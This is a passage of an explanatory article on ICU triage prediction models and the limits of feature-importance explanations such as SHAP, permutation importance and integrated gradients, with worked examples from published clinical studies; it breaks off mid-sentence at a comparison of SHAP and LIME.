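# What feature-importance explanations can and cannot tell clinicians in ICU triage

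## What is ICU triage, and what do feature-importance explanations show?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may fail within hours. It has ventilators and other equipment that ordinary wards lack, and it has a nurse for every one or two patients. ICU triage means deciding which patients enter the unit, which stay and which leave, and in what order. Researchers have trained machine-learning models to help with these decisions and often publish the models with a feature-importance explanation, which gives each input variable, or feature, a number showing how much the model's output or accuracy depends on it. Whether a doctor or nurse can use those numbers depends on what triage involves and what the models predict.

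### How triage works

Most requests for an ICU bed come from the emergency department. *Triage of Critically Ill Patients* (Sridharan, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) reviewed a year of requests at Fribourg Hospital in Switzerland and found that 58% came from the emergency department, 24% from the operating theatre or recovery room, and 15% from the wards, where doctors ask for a bed when a patient deteriorates.

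The US Society of Critical Care Medicine's *ICU Admission, Discharge, and Triage Guidelines* (Nates, Nunnally and colleagues, 2016) advise moving patients out of the ICU once they are stable and no longer need ICU monitoring. Patients still at high risk should go to a step-down unit, where staff monitor them more closely than on an ordinary ward. *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria* (White, Cardenas and Nates, 2017) summarises the society's five priority levels for choosing between patients when requests outnumber beds. The highest level is for critically ill patients who can benefit from life support and have no limits on their care, and the lowest is for dying patients, for whom palliative care would do more good.

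Little evidence supports such rules. The 2016 guidelines list bed availability, prognosis and potential to benefit among the grounds for admission. They advise against using a severity score alone to decide the level of care, because scores predict individual deaths poorly. In *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults*, Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash (2026) found too little evidence to recommend for or against using a formal triage tool during crisis-level shortages.

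An intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care, usually makes the final decision on ICU admission, but seldom alone. *Physicians' Views and Agreement about Patient- and Context-Related Factors Influencing ICU Admission* (Cullati, Perneger and colleagues, 2021) describes the process in Geneva, where the ward doctor decides whether to call the intensivist, the intensivist examines the patient, and the two then discuss the case and decide. *An observational study of critical care physicians' assessment and decision-making practices* (Charlesworth, Mort and Smith) followed 71 referrals in a large English hospital, 24 of which ended in admission. Some came by phone and others as automatic alerts from a system that scores vital signs. The doctors weighed each case as a whole, without fixed cut-offs, and often checked with a colleague. Several times a ward team asked for an ICU bed because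 it was struggling to provide ordinary nursing or medical care.

This process takes minutes to hours. The 2016 guidelines suggest getting non-trauma patients from the emergency department to the ICU in under six hours. *Epidemiology of unplanned intensive care admissions through inhospital referrals*, an interim audit of 22 patients, recorded an average of 70 minutes between referral and review by the ICU team. *Delayed intensive care unit admission from the emergency department* reports that at King Saud Medical City in Riyadh, where the ICU runs at 95% occupancy, the ICU team shares the patient's care in the emergency department if no bed comes free within 60 minutes.

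The doctors work from vital signs, whatever blood results and scans are back, the medical history, and what the patient or family can say about the patient's wishes and life at home. Some of this information is missing or wrong. *Ethical conflicts during the process of deciding about ICU admission* (Svantesson, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) draws on 45 cases in six English hospitals. In one scene, a composite of several cases, a breathless patient tries to rip off her oxygen mask while the intensivist asks whether she can manage the stairs. She says yes to everything, but her family later tells him that her answers were wrong.

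Experienced doctors also often disagree about whom to admit. In *The ICUPASS Study*, Chacko, Kanna and colleagues (2026) asked 83 hospital staff in the English West Midlands to read ten written cases and rate how likely they would be to admit each patient on a ten-point scale. Of these staff, 47 were senior ICU doctors who make these decisions. An expert panel had classed four of the cases as clear admissions, but the middle half of the senior doctors' ratings for those cases still spanned four points, as wide as for the cases the panel had called ambiguous. In Geneva, Cullati and colleagues questioned the ward doctor and the intensivist soon after each joint decision and found little agreement on which considerations had mattered. The pairs' kappa scores on the thirteen factors ranged from 0.02 to 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

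### What a triage model predicts

A prediction model is a formula that a computer fits to past records. Each record holds a patient's features and an outcome label, which is the event the model predicts. Once fitted, the model takes a new patient's features and returns a risk between 0 and 100%.

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for triage patients admitted*, built models of this kind to predict which emergency patients would go to the ICU. Their data covered 189,167 adult emergency patients from one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of whom 10,042 (5.3%) went to the ICU. They tried three sets of inputs:

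- the Emergency Severity Index alone, a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that a nurse assigns on arrival;
- seven triage measurements, including temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and a pain score;
- those seven measurements plus age, sex, medical history and the complaint that brought the patient in.

They compared nine algorithms on the second and third sets. The algorithms ranged from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

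The main measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who went to the ICU than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. The nurse's severity index scored only 0.68 because it put 62% of the ICU patients in level 2, along with 49% of everyone else. The triage measurements alone reached 0.76 at best. With the full set of inputs, gradient boosting and logistic regression both reached 0.81.

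The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so halving every predicted risk doesn't change it. Calibration is a separate measure of whether predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. In *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) built a model at three Mayo Clinic emergency departments to predict admission to any hospital bed, a broader and more common outcome than ICU admission. Its AUC was 0.870, but according to their calibration figures, a raw output of 50% corresponded to a real admission rate of about one third. A simple rescaling corrected the risks without changing the AUC.

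The Boston figures also need careful interpretation because Liu and colleagues balanced the groups by randomly discarding most of the patients who did not go to the ICU. They report that 74% of the patients their best model flagged went to the ICU and that 72% of those it did not flag stayed out. These two figures make sense only for a sample in which about half the patients went to the ICU. Among all the patients, about 95% stayed out, so even a model that flagged nobody would score 95% on the second measure. At the hospital's true ICU rate of 5.3%, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would mean that roughly one flagged patient in seven went to the ICU.

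A more basic problem is that the label "was admitted to the ICU" records a past decision as well as an illness. *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality* notes that patients in England are more likely to be admitted when more beds are free. In Fribourg, Sridharan and colleagues found that intensivists turned away more patients as "too well" when the unit was fuller, at night, and when the request came from a ward. Two patients with the same readings can therefore have opposite labels.

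The label "not admitted" is just as mixed. It covers patients with a sprained ankle, patients who refused intensive care, patients whom doctors thought too sick to benefit, and patients for whom there was no bed. In Fribourg, 3.9% of requests were turned down for lack of a bed and another 2.5% because the patient was considered too sick. A model trained on such labels may learn to give a low score to someone who is close to death.

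In *Machine learning-based triage model for elderly traumatic brain injury patients*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from 316 older patients with head injuries at a Chinese hospital to predict "historical ICU triage disposition". They warn that the model may have learned the hospital's own habits, including its over-triage and under-triage, and that its output does not establish who needed intensive care. An AUC of 1 on this label would mean that the model perfectly imitated past decisions, including the mistaken ones. The same caution applies to the Boston models.

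### Rankings, local explanations and their charts

Feature-importance explanations can be global or local. A global ranking orders features by importance across a group of patients. A local explanation gives each feature's contribution to the prediction for one patient. Liu et al., Brown et al. and Lin et al. all used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that can produce both. SHAP starts from a baseline, often the average prediction over a dataset, and divides the difference between that baseline and one patient's prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its SHAP value.

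The simplest way to show a global ranking is a bar chart with one bar per feature and the longest at the top. Each bar's length is usually the average size of that feature's SHAP values, ignoring their sign. In the Mayo Clinic model, the feature that ranked highest was the nurse's severity index, which is itself a human judgment about urgency.

A bar chart of this kind doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered predicted risk, but a beeswarm plot does. Each feature has a row, and each row has one dot per patient. A dot to the right of the centre line means the feature raised that patient's predicted risk, and a dot to the left means the feature lowered it. The dot's colour shows whether the patient's value for that feature was high or low. If the dots for the oldest patients cluster on the right of the age row, their age raised their predicted risk.

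The usual chart for a single patient is a waterfall plot, which starts at the baseline and moves up or down one feature at a time until it reaches the prediction. A force plot places the same contributions end to end along a line, with red arrows for features that raise the risk and blue arrows for those that lower it. Brown and colleagues give the example of a 79-year-old who was short of breath, with an oxygen saturation of 89%. The model estimated an 85% chance of hospital admission, and the influential features were the low oxygen, the age, the complaint and a diastolic blood pressure of 66.

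Few clinicians would dispute that list. In a stranger example, a 97-year-old has a predicted risk of 90%, and the main contributions include a respiratory rate of 16, which Brown and colleagues call elevated although it is ordinary for an adult at rest. They acknowledge that some of their model's predictions were hard to explain.

The units can also mislead. The force plot that Lin and colleagues print for a low-risk patient ends at −3.08, which cannot be a probability. Such plots often use log-odds, and on that scale −3.08 is a risk of about 4%, but a busy reader might not make the conversion.

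### Three questions a clinician might ask

Suppose a patient's waterfall plot shows low systolic blood pressure as the largest contribution. A clinician could ask three quite different questions about the plot.

One question is what the model used, which the plot is designed to answer. It shows that the low reading raised the predicted risk, and by how much relative to the baseline. This can be useful, particularly when a feature has little to do with the patient's body. For instance, the Mayo Clinic charts include a feature for which of the three sites the patient attended.

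A clinician who asks "What is wrong with this patient?" wants a diagnosis. Low blood pressure can come from bleeding, infection, heart failure or a tablet taken that morning. If the model's inputs do not distinguish these causes, the bar for blood pressure on the feature-importance chart looks the same for all of them.

The question "What should I do?" is about the consequences of actions such as giving fluid, starting a drug to raise blood pressure, or using the last ICU bed for this patient when another is waiting. A strong predictor need not be a cause of the outcome or a sensible target for treatment. The Boston models also lacked much of the information that doctors are meant to weigh under the triage guidelines, such as the number of free beds, the patient's wishes and how much the patient stood to gain from intensive care.

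Liu and colleagues end their abstract with the sentence "Interpretable ML aids clinical decisions during triage." This is a claim about what clinicians do, but the study used only past records, and no clinician used the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that further research must confirm whether the model can improve clinical decisions. Brown and colleagues, who present much the same charts, describe any gain in clinicians' trust or in the running of the department as an untested hypothesis.

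## How are importance scores calculated?

Some feature-importance methods measure how much accuracy a model loses without a feature. Others measure how much the feature changes the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The same variable in the same model can therefore rank near the top by one measure and near the bottom by the other, and charts titled "feature importance" often don't show which measure they use.

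### Regression coefficients and tree splits

In logistic regression, the coefficients themselves can serve as importance scores. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_Kx_K$$

Here *p* is the predicted risk, *b* is a constant, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome. If one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same, the log-odds that the model outputs change by that feature's coefficient.

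Raw coefficients rank features poorly because they depend on units. One mmHg is a trivial change in blood pressure, while one mmol/L is a substantial change in lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, so blood pressure may get the smaller coefficient even if it matters more. The usual remedy, described in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021), is to measure every feature in standard deviations and rank the coefficients by size, ignoring their sign. Liu and colleagues instead rescaled their variables to run from 0 to 1. Each coefficient in their logistic regression is therefore the change in log-odds across a variable's whole recorded range, and a single extreme reading can alter it.

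Overlapping features cause a deeper problem. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which one feature is an exact copy of another. A formula can use only the original, use only the copy, or split the weight equally between them. These three formulas make identical predictions for every real patient, but their coefficients are quite different.

Tree models have no coefficients. A decision tree sorts patients with yes/no questions, called splits, such as "Is lactate above 4?" A useful split separates patients who had the outcome from those who did not. One common measure of how mixed a group is, called its impurity, is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share with the outcome. Suppose 50 of 100 patients went to the ICU, which gives an impurity of 0.5. The lactate split divides them into two groups of 50, with 40 ICU patients in one and 10 in the other. Each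 group has an impurity of 0.32, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18. Split-based importance, also known as gain, adds up these reductions over every split that uses the feature, in every tree. It measures how much the feature improved the model's fit to its training data.

A feature's gain can fall even when the model changes to rely on it more, a known flaw that Nohara and colleagues cite from earlier work by Lundberg. Exact copies of a feature are also a problem. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a tree can split equally well on either copy, so across many trees both receive credit, in proportions that depend on how the software breaks ties.

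These flaws don't always matter much in practice. Nohara and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model on 1,714 features from 1,534 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital to predict who would leave with significant disability. They ranked the features by gain and by SHAP, and 18 of the top 20 were the same.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures accuracy lost. The analyst records the model's accuracy on a set of patients, shuffles one column, say lactate, so that each patient receives somebody else's value, and runs the model again:

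$$\text{importance of lactate} = \text{accuracy before shuffling} - \text{accuracy after shuffling}$$

If the AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.78, lactate's importance score is 0.03. The score applies to the whole group of patients and doesn't show whether high lactate raised or lowered any patient's risk.

Permutation importance uses the same model throughout, whereas leave-one-out importance requires the analyst to delete the feature's column and train a new model without it. Raskutti and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data in which features came in nearly identical pairs and the outcome depended on both features in each pair. Permutation importance scored both features highly because the model used both, while leave-one-out importance scored both near zero because the remaining feature made up for the missing one.

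Both results are correct. A hospital needs the leave-one-out score to learn whether it could stop collecting a measurement, and an auditor needs the permutation score to see what the current model relies on.

### SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its players. The features are the players, and the prediction is the earnings. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's prediction when it has only the features in the set *S*. With *K* features in all, the share of feature *i* is

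$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,K\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to the features in *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when all *K* features are put in random order. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when feature *i* is added, across every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

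Consider a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, and a model that gives these risks:

| What the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| High lactate | 15% |
| Low blood pressure | 10% |
| Both | 40% |

If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 5% to 15%, which is 10 percentage points. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 10% to 40%, which is 30 points. The average is 20. Blood pressure adds 5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, for an average of 15.

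The two shares sum to 35 points, exactly the gap between 5% and 40%. This is the additivity property, and it holds for any number of features:

$$\text{prediction} = \text{baseline} + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_K$$

Because SHAP values are additive, the bars in a waterfall plot end at the prediction. But additivity can hide how the model combines features. Abnormal lactate alone adds 10 points, abnormal blood pressure alone adds 5, and having both adds another 20. SHAP splits those 20 points equally between the two features, and the chart shows two separate bars with no sign that the features' effects depend on each other.

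The mathematical justification for Shapley's rule is that no other rule meets all four conditions that Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable features must get equal shares, a feature that never changes *v* must get zero, and the shares for a sum of two games must be the sums of the shares. In the proof, *v* is given, but SHAP's users have to choose how to define it.

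The calculation also takes a lot of computing time, because twenty features have more than a million subsets. Software therefore uses faster methods. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to get exact answers quickly, while KernelSHAP works with any model and estimates the shares from a sample of subsets.

For a group of *N* patients, the average that sets the length of each bar in a global ranking is

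$$\text{global importance of feature } i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \bigl|\phi_i^{(j)}\bigr|$$

The true outcomes appear nowhere in this formula. A feature that pushes predictions hard in the wrong direction still gets a high score.

The averaging also favours features that affect many patients a little over features that affect a few patients a lot. In Liu and colleagues' data, fewer than 1 patient in 100 arrived with a complaint of "low blood pressure", but 28% of those patients went to the ICU. Suppose such a complaint adds 30 points to the predicted risk of 1 patient in 100 and almost nothing for the rest. Its global score is about 0.3, lower than that of a feature that moves every patient's risk by 1 point. Nohara and colleagues propose ranking features by the variance of their SHAP values, which would put the rare complaint well ahead (about 9 against 1). Neither ranking is the correct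 one, but rare, alarming signs do matter in triage.

### Adding a test that carries no new information

If the same model also receives a second blood test that carries exactly the same information as lactate, the risk is 15% given either test or both, and 40% given either test and low blood pressure. The second test doesn't change the patient's risk or what a doctor could learn about the patient.

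Three features can arrive in six orders. In the version of SHAP that conditions on known values, whichever lactate-type test comes second adds nothing:

| Order of arrival | Lactate | Second test | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, second test, blood pressure | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Lactate, blood pressure, second test | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Second test, lactate, blood pressure | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Second test, blood pressure, lactate | 0 | 10 | 25 |
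| Blood pressure, lactate, second test | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Blood pressure, second test, lactate | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| **Average** | **8.3** | **8.3** | **18.3** |

Adding a second lactate-type test lowers lactate's score from 20 to 8.3 and raises blood pressure's from 15 to 18.3. Lactate's score falls because the two tests split the credit. Blood pressure's score rises because it adds 25 points whenever a lactate-type test comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders with two such tests, up from half with one.

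Hospital data contain many overlapping measurements, so a variable's rank depends partly on how many near-duplicates of it the developers included. Nohara and colleagues' stroke model had ten separate scores for activities of daily living, and each ranked modestly. When the researchers added the ten sets of SHAP values together, the group became the second most important feature, roughly level with the stroke severity score.

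Adding the scores afterwards only partly fixes the problem. In the lactate example, the pair's combined score is 16.7, still below the score for blood pressure. To get back to 20 and 15, the analyst must treat the two tests as one feature before calculating the scores.

### Correlated inputs and impossible patients

A trained model usually needs a number in every field, so it cannot simply leave out a patient's diastolic blood pressure. SHAP software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. It can choose those values in two ways:

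$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal version keeps the patient's known values and draws the rest from anyone in the reference data, which breaks the correlations between the known and drawn values. The conditional version preserves those correlations by drawing only from patients who match on the known values. The two versions give the same scores when the features are independent, but clinical measurements seldom are.

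A patient with a systolic pressure of 75 cannot have a diastolic pressure above 75, because diastolic pressure is the low point of each heartbeat's pressure wave. The median diastolic pressure among Liu and colleagues' non-ICU patients was 76. If the marginal version draws diastolic pressures from that group, about half the patients it creates are physically impossible.

The model was not trained on such patients, so its outputs for them are unreliable, yet they still feed into the SHAP values. *shapr* (2025), a paper on SHAP software, warns that this can lead to misleading conclusions when features depend strongly on each other. People can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial cases, so SHAP did not reveal the discrimination.

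The conditional version avoids most impossible combinations of readings, but it requires estimating which diastolic pressures go with a systolic of 75, a high lactate and an age of 80, and few past patients will match on all three. The simplest approach is to use only exact matches. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that if no one else in the data shares any of the patient's readings, the only match is the patient, and every feature receives the same score.

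The conditional version also gives credit to features the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data from 442 people with diabetes, and the model used only three of the ten variables. Conditional SHAP gave the other seven nonzero scores because they were correlated with variables the model used. When the researchers filled gaps with values from a fixed baseline patient instead, all seven scored zero.

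The same difference appears in the lactate example. If the model ignored the second test, the marginal version would give that test a score of zero and leave the other scores unchanged.

Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version as the default for tables of data like those in triage studies, supplemented by the conditional version where features are meaningfully linked. That seems right for checking what a model uses, since a feature the formula doesn't use should not appear on the chart. The conditional version comes closer to showing what a reading indicates about a patient's predicted risk, including indirectly through other readings. Another version, causal Shapley values, fills the gaps according to a diagram of what causes what. All of these are called SHAP, so two studies can report "SHAP values" that are not comparable.

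### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients is a method for models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, such as neural networks. It doesn't work on tree models, whose output moves in jumps. The analyst picks a baseline patient *x′* and moves in a straight line from that patient's values to the real patient's values *x*. At each small step, the software measures how steeply the output responds to each feature:

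$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In integrated gradients, a feature's score is the average slope of the model's output with respect to that feature, taken along a straight path from the baseline to the patient's values, multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the baseline value for that feature. Like SHAP values, the scores measure change in the model's output and add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline prediction.

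Measuring the steepness only at the patient's own values would be simpler, but it can miss an important feature. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5*x*), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 but is almost flat at *x* = 1, with a slope of 0.034. Similarly, if a patient's predicted risk is already near its maximum, a little more lactate would barely change the prediction, even if lactate was what made it so high.

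The scores depend on the baseline. In another of Sarpong and Commey's examples, the model multiplies two features, and the patient has a value of 1 for both. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit because only its value differs from the baseline. Both sets of scores are correct for the baseline used.

SHAP values also depend on the comparison used, which is usually a reference group instead of a single baseline patient. For logistic regression, Nohara and colleagues give a feature's SHAP value on the log-odds scale as its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the group's average.

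Liu and colleagues' data show how much the comparison group can matter. Median systolic pressure was 122 among the ICU patients and 133 among the others. If we treat these medians as means, the average is about 132 across the whole emergency department and about 128 in a sample with equal numbers from each group. Suppose lower pressure raises the predicted risk. A reading of 130 then pushes the risk up when compared with the whole department, because it is below average there, but pushes it down when compared with the balanced sample, so the bar changes colour even though the patient and the model are the same.

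### Log-odds and probability

Many SHAP plots show contributions in log-odds, so the same size bar can represent different changes in probability, depending on the risk before that contribution is added. A contribution of +1 raises a patient's predicted risk from 5% to 12.5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%.

A contribution in log-odds converts directly into a multiplier of the odds. Nohara and colleagues found that SHAP values for the stroke severity score differed by at most about 0.8, a difference that multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by about 2.2.

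The starting point, or baseline, of a log-odds plot is an average of log-odds, so converting it to a probability won't necessarily give the average risk. For example, if one patient has a risk of 1% and another 50%, their average risk is 25.5%, but the average of their log-odds converts to a probability of only 9%.

### Baseline and scale in the Boston models

Liu and colleagues illustrate their SHAP charts with one patient, Case 16. Their logistic regression gave this patient a probability of 77%, their random forest 84% and their gradient boosting 96%. The text calls these probabilities of sepsis, apparently a slip for ICU admission. They describe the baseline as "the average risk in the dataset" but don't specify whether they mean the original data, where the average is 5.3%, or a balanced sample, where it is 50%.

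The difference matters because Liu and colleagues relied mainly on undersampling, the random discarding of non-ICU patients, and report no recalibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for balancing data, explains that a model trained on balanced data gives probabilities that are too high for the rarer outcome. The size of the error is easy to estimate. In the original data, patients who stayed out of the ICU outnumbered ICU patients by 17.8 to 1. A model trained on equal numbers overstates the odds by about that factor:

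$$\text{odds at the true rate} = \text{odds from the balanced model} \times \frac{0.053}{0.947}$$

If Liu and colleagues trained the three models in their charts on balanced data and did not recalibrate them, Case 16's risks become:

| Model | Published probability | Probability at the true 5.3% rate, if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77% | 16% |
| Random forest | 84% | 23% |
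| Gradient boosting | 96% | 57% |

The article's figures conflict on whether the condition holds. It reports a net benefit of 0.47, but net benefit cannot exceed the share of patients who have the outcome, so this value is impossible at a 5.3% ICU rate and fits a balanced sample. It also reports Brier scores of about 0.045 for these three models. The Brier score is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, and giving every patient a 5.3% risk would score 0.050 in the original data. A score of 0.045 therefore fits well-calibrated predictions at the true rate, in which case the published probabilities would need no correction. Readers cannot tell whether gradient boosting's estimate of Case 16's real risk is 96% or closer to 57%.

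The correction is approximate. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets, including one for predicting death within 48 hours in an ICU. Balancing the training data did not improve the AUC and generally made calibration worse. They also cite earlier simulations in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the miscalibration.

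This error would be hard to spot in a SHAP chart. The correction subtracts 2.88 from every patient's log-odds, so on that scale every bar keeps its length and only the start and end of the plot move, as long as the reference patients stay the same. On the probability scale, the bars do change. For the logistic regression, they would add up to 27 points in the balanced version (from 50% to 77%) but only about 10 in the corrected one (from 5% to 16%).

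### What a score of zero means

It is tempting to read the bottom of a ranking as a list of variables that don't matter. Raskutti and colleagues separate several things this could mean. The variable might have no association with the outcome, add nothing once the other variables are known, cost no accuracy when removed, play no part in the model's formula, or have no causal effect. A variable can be irrelevant in one of these senses and important in another, and the methods differ in what a zero can establish:

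| Method | What the score measures | What a zero shows |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient | Change in log-odds per standard deviation | The formula ignores the feature, though it may use a near-copy |
| Split-based importance | Improvement in fit to the training data | The trees gained nothing from the feature, perhaps because they used a near-copy |
| Permutation importance | Accuracy lost after shuffling | Shuffling did no net harm to accuracy, though individual predictions may change |
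| Leave-one-out importance | Accuracy lost after retraining | The other features can replace it |
| SHAP, one patient | Change in output from the baseline | The feature made no net difference for this patient |
| Integrated gradients | Change in output from the baseline | The feature had no effect on the route, its effects cancelled out, or the patient's value equals the baseline |

A model can depend on a feature even if that feature's SHAP value is zero for every patient. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model with two features whose real data all lie on a ring. The output depends on both features, but the marginal SHAP value of one is zero at every point on the ring, because they chose the model's outputs for impossible cases, off the ring, so that the contributions cancelled. They propose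 shuffling every column of the data separately before calculating SHAP values, which brings in the impossible cases. They prove that a feature with a score of zero on this wider set is unnecessary.

That example is artificial, but the opposite error, a positive score for a redundant feature, arises much more easily. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which one measurement influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third affects the outcome directly. Once the third is known, the first adds nothing to the prediction. It still gets a positive Shapley value, because in some orders it is added before the others and improves the prediction. The paper proposes scoring each feature by its smallest contribution instead of its average, which gives the first measurement zero. But when Raskutti and colleagues tested this rule on simulated outcomes that depended on pairs of features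 acting together, it gave every feature zero, including those that affected the outcome.

Low scores can still help simplify a model if the simpler version is then tested. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, used SHAP to simplify a model that predicted falls among 245,614 Scottish patients. They dropped 22 of the 58 variables because their average contributions were negligible, refitted the model, and tested it on patients whose data had not been used to fit it. It ranked patients by risk about as well as the full model. This justified leaving the 22 variables out of that model, given the 36 that remained, but it did not show that any of the 22, which came from a list of known risk factors and drugs, is unrelated to falls.

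## Can a global ranking of variables guide a triage decision?

A clinician who relies on a global ranking makes two assumptions. The first is that the ranking reflects the patients, so another good model built from the same records would produce much the same list. The second is that a variable's importance across thousands of past patients carries over to the patient who needs a bed now. Researchers have tested the first assumption several times, with mixed results. The second fails for simple arithmetical reasons that would still apply with a better model.

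### Four mortality models built from the same records

*Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* (Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues, 2022) compares four models trained to predict which ICU patients would die in hospital. The data came from eICU, a public database of US intensive care stays in 2014 and 2015. All four models had the same inputs, roughly those of the established severity score APACHE IV, including age, diagnosis, and the worst value of each vital sign and blood test in the first 24 hours. About 10% of the patients died. All the patients had already spent at least a day in the ICU, so the study shows how models use clinical data but not who should be admitted.

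| Model | AUC | Was the coma score the top feature? | Effect of a high fever on predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | Yes | Lowers it |
| Adaptive boosting | 0.863 | No | Lowers it |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | Yes | Lowers it |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | Yes | Raises it |

The coma score is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). Age and being on a ventilator also ranked high in all four models, and temperature was always in the top twelve. Stenwig and colleagues conclude that the models "mostly agreed on feature importance", and anyone comparing the four bar charts would probably conclude the same.

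But the models used temperature in opposite ways. One patient, who survived, had a temperature of 40.6°C. In the logistic regression and the random forest, this fever was the second-largest contribution towards a prediction of survival. In naive Bayes it was the largest contribution towards a prediction of death, which is closer to what a doctor would expect.

The reason is fairly clear for logistic regression, which has one coefficient for temperature, so its log-odds can only rise or fall in a straight line. Low temperatures went with more deaths in these records, so the line slopes downwards and the highest fevers lower the predicted risk most. The random forest also scored high temperatures as protective, even though it can fit a curve, and Stenwig and colleagues did not investigate why. Even if the pattern is real among treated ICU patients, it would be a poor reason to feel reassured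 by a fever of 40.6°C.

The models also differed in calibration. Among patients to whom the random forest gave a 60% risk of death, about 30% died. Adaptive boosting gave almost every patient a risk between 48% and 51%, yet its AUC was slightly higher than that of APACHE IV, which was much better calibrated. Stenwig and colleagues deliberately left the models uncalibrated to show such differences. Recalibration might have fixed much of the problem, but a hospital could not have discovered the problem from the rankings.

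Because bar charts don't show direction, they can also hide mistakes. *Interpretive machine learning predicts short-term mortality risk in elderly sepsis patients* describes mortality as rising with the coma score, although a higher score means the patient is more conscious. This may be a slip in the text or a variable coded backwards, but the coma score's bar would be the same length in either case.

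### Three probabilities for one patient

Models with nearly equal AUCs can also give the same patient very different risks. Liu and colleagues' three models had AUCs of 0.80 or 0.81, but their risk estimates for Case 16 in Boston were 77%, 84% and 96%. As odds, these are about 3 to 1, 5 to 1 and 24 to 1, so the highest odds are about seven times the lowest.

The possible error from balancing the training data can't explain this gap, because correcting for it would divide all three odds by the same number. If a hospital flagged patients above 50%, gradient boosting would still flag Case 16 after the correction, and the other two algorithms would not.

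Two models with the same AUC can disagree about individual patients because they can order the same share of patient pairs correctly while making their mistakes on different patients. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models with similar overall error give the same person different predictions.

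Liu and colleagues write that the algorithms used slightly different variables and weights but "all could assist healthcare professionals in clinical judgment". It is hard to see how a clinician would choose among the three estimates for Case 16. However, this is a single illustrative patient, and the article doesn't report how often the estimates differ this much.

### The disagreement problem

Even explanations of the same model can conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this problem. The researchers applied six explanation methods to eight models on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They also interviewed people who use such methods at work, 84% of whom had run into the problem. The researchers found no principled way in which these people resolved it.

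A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, with a setting for how much agreement to require. This could make a model easier to describe, but the methods can agree perfectly even when the model is bad. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) looks for the causes of disagreement and traces part of the confusion to the choice of baseline.

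Recent clinical studies mostly compare SHAP with LIME, a method that makes small changes to one patient's data and fits a simple linear formula to the model's responses. Their results vary widely:

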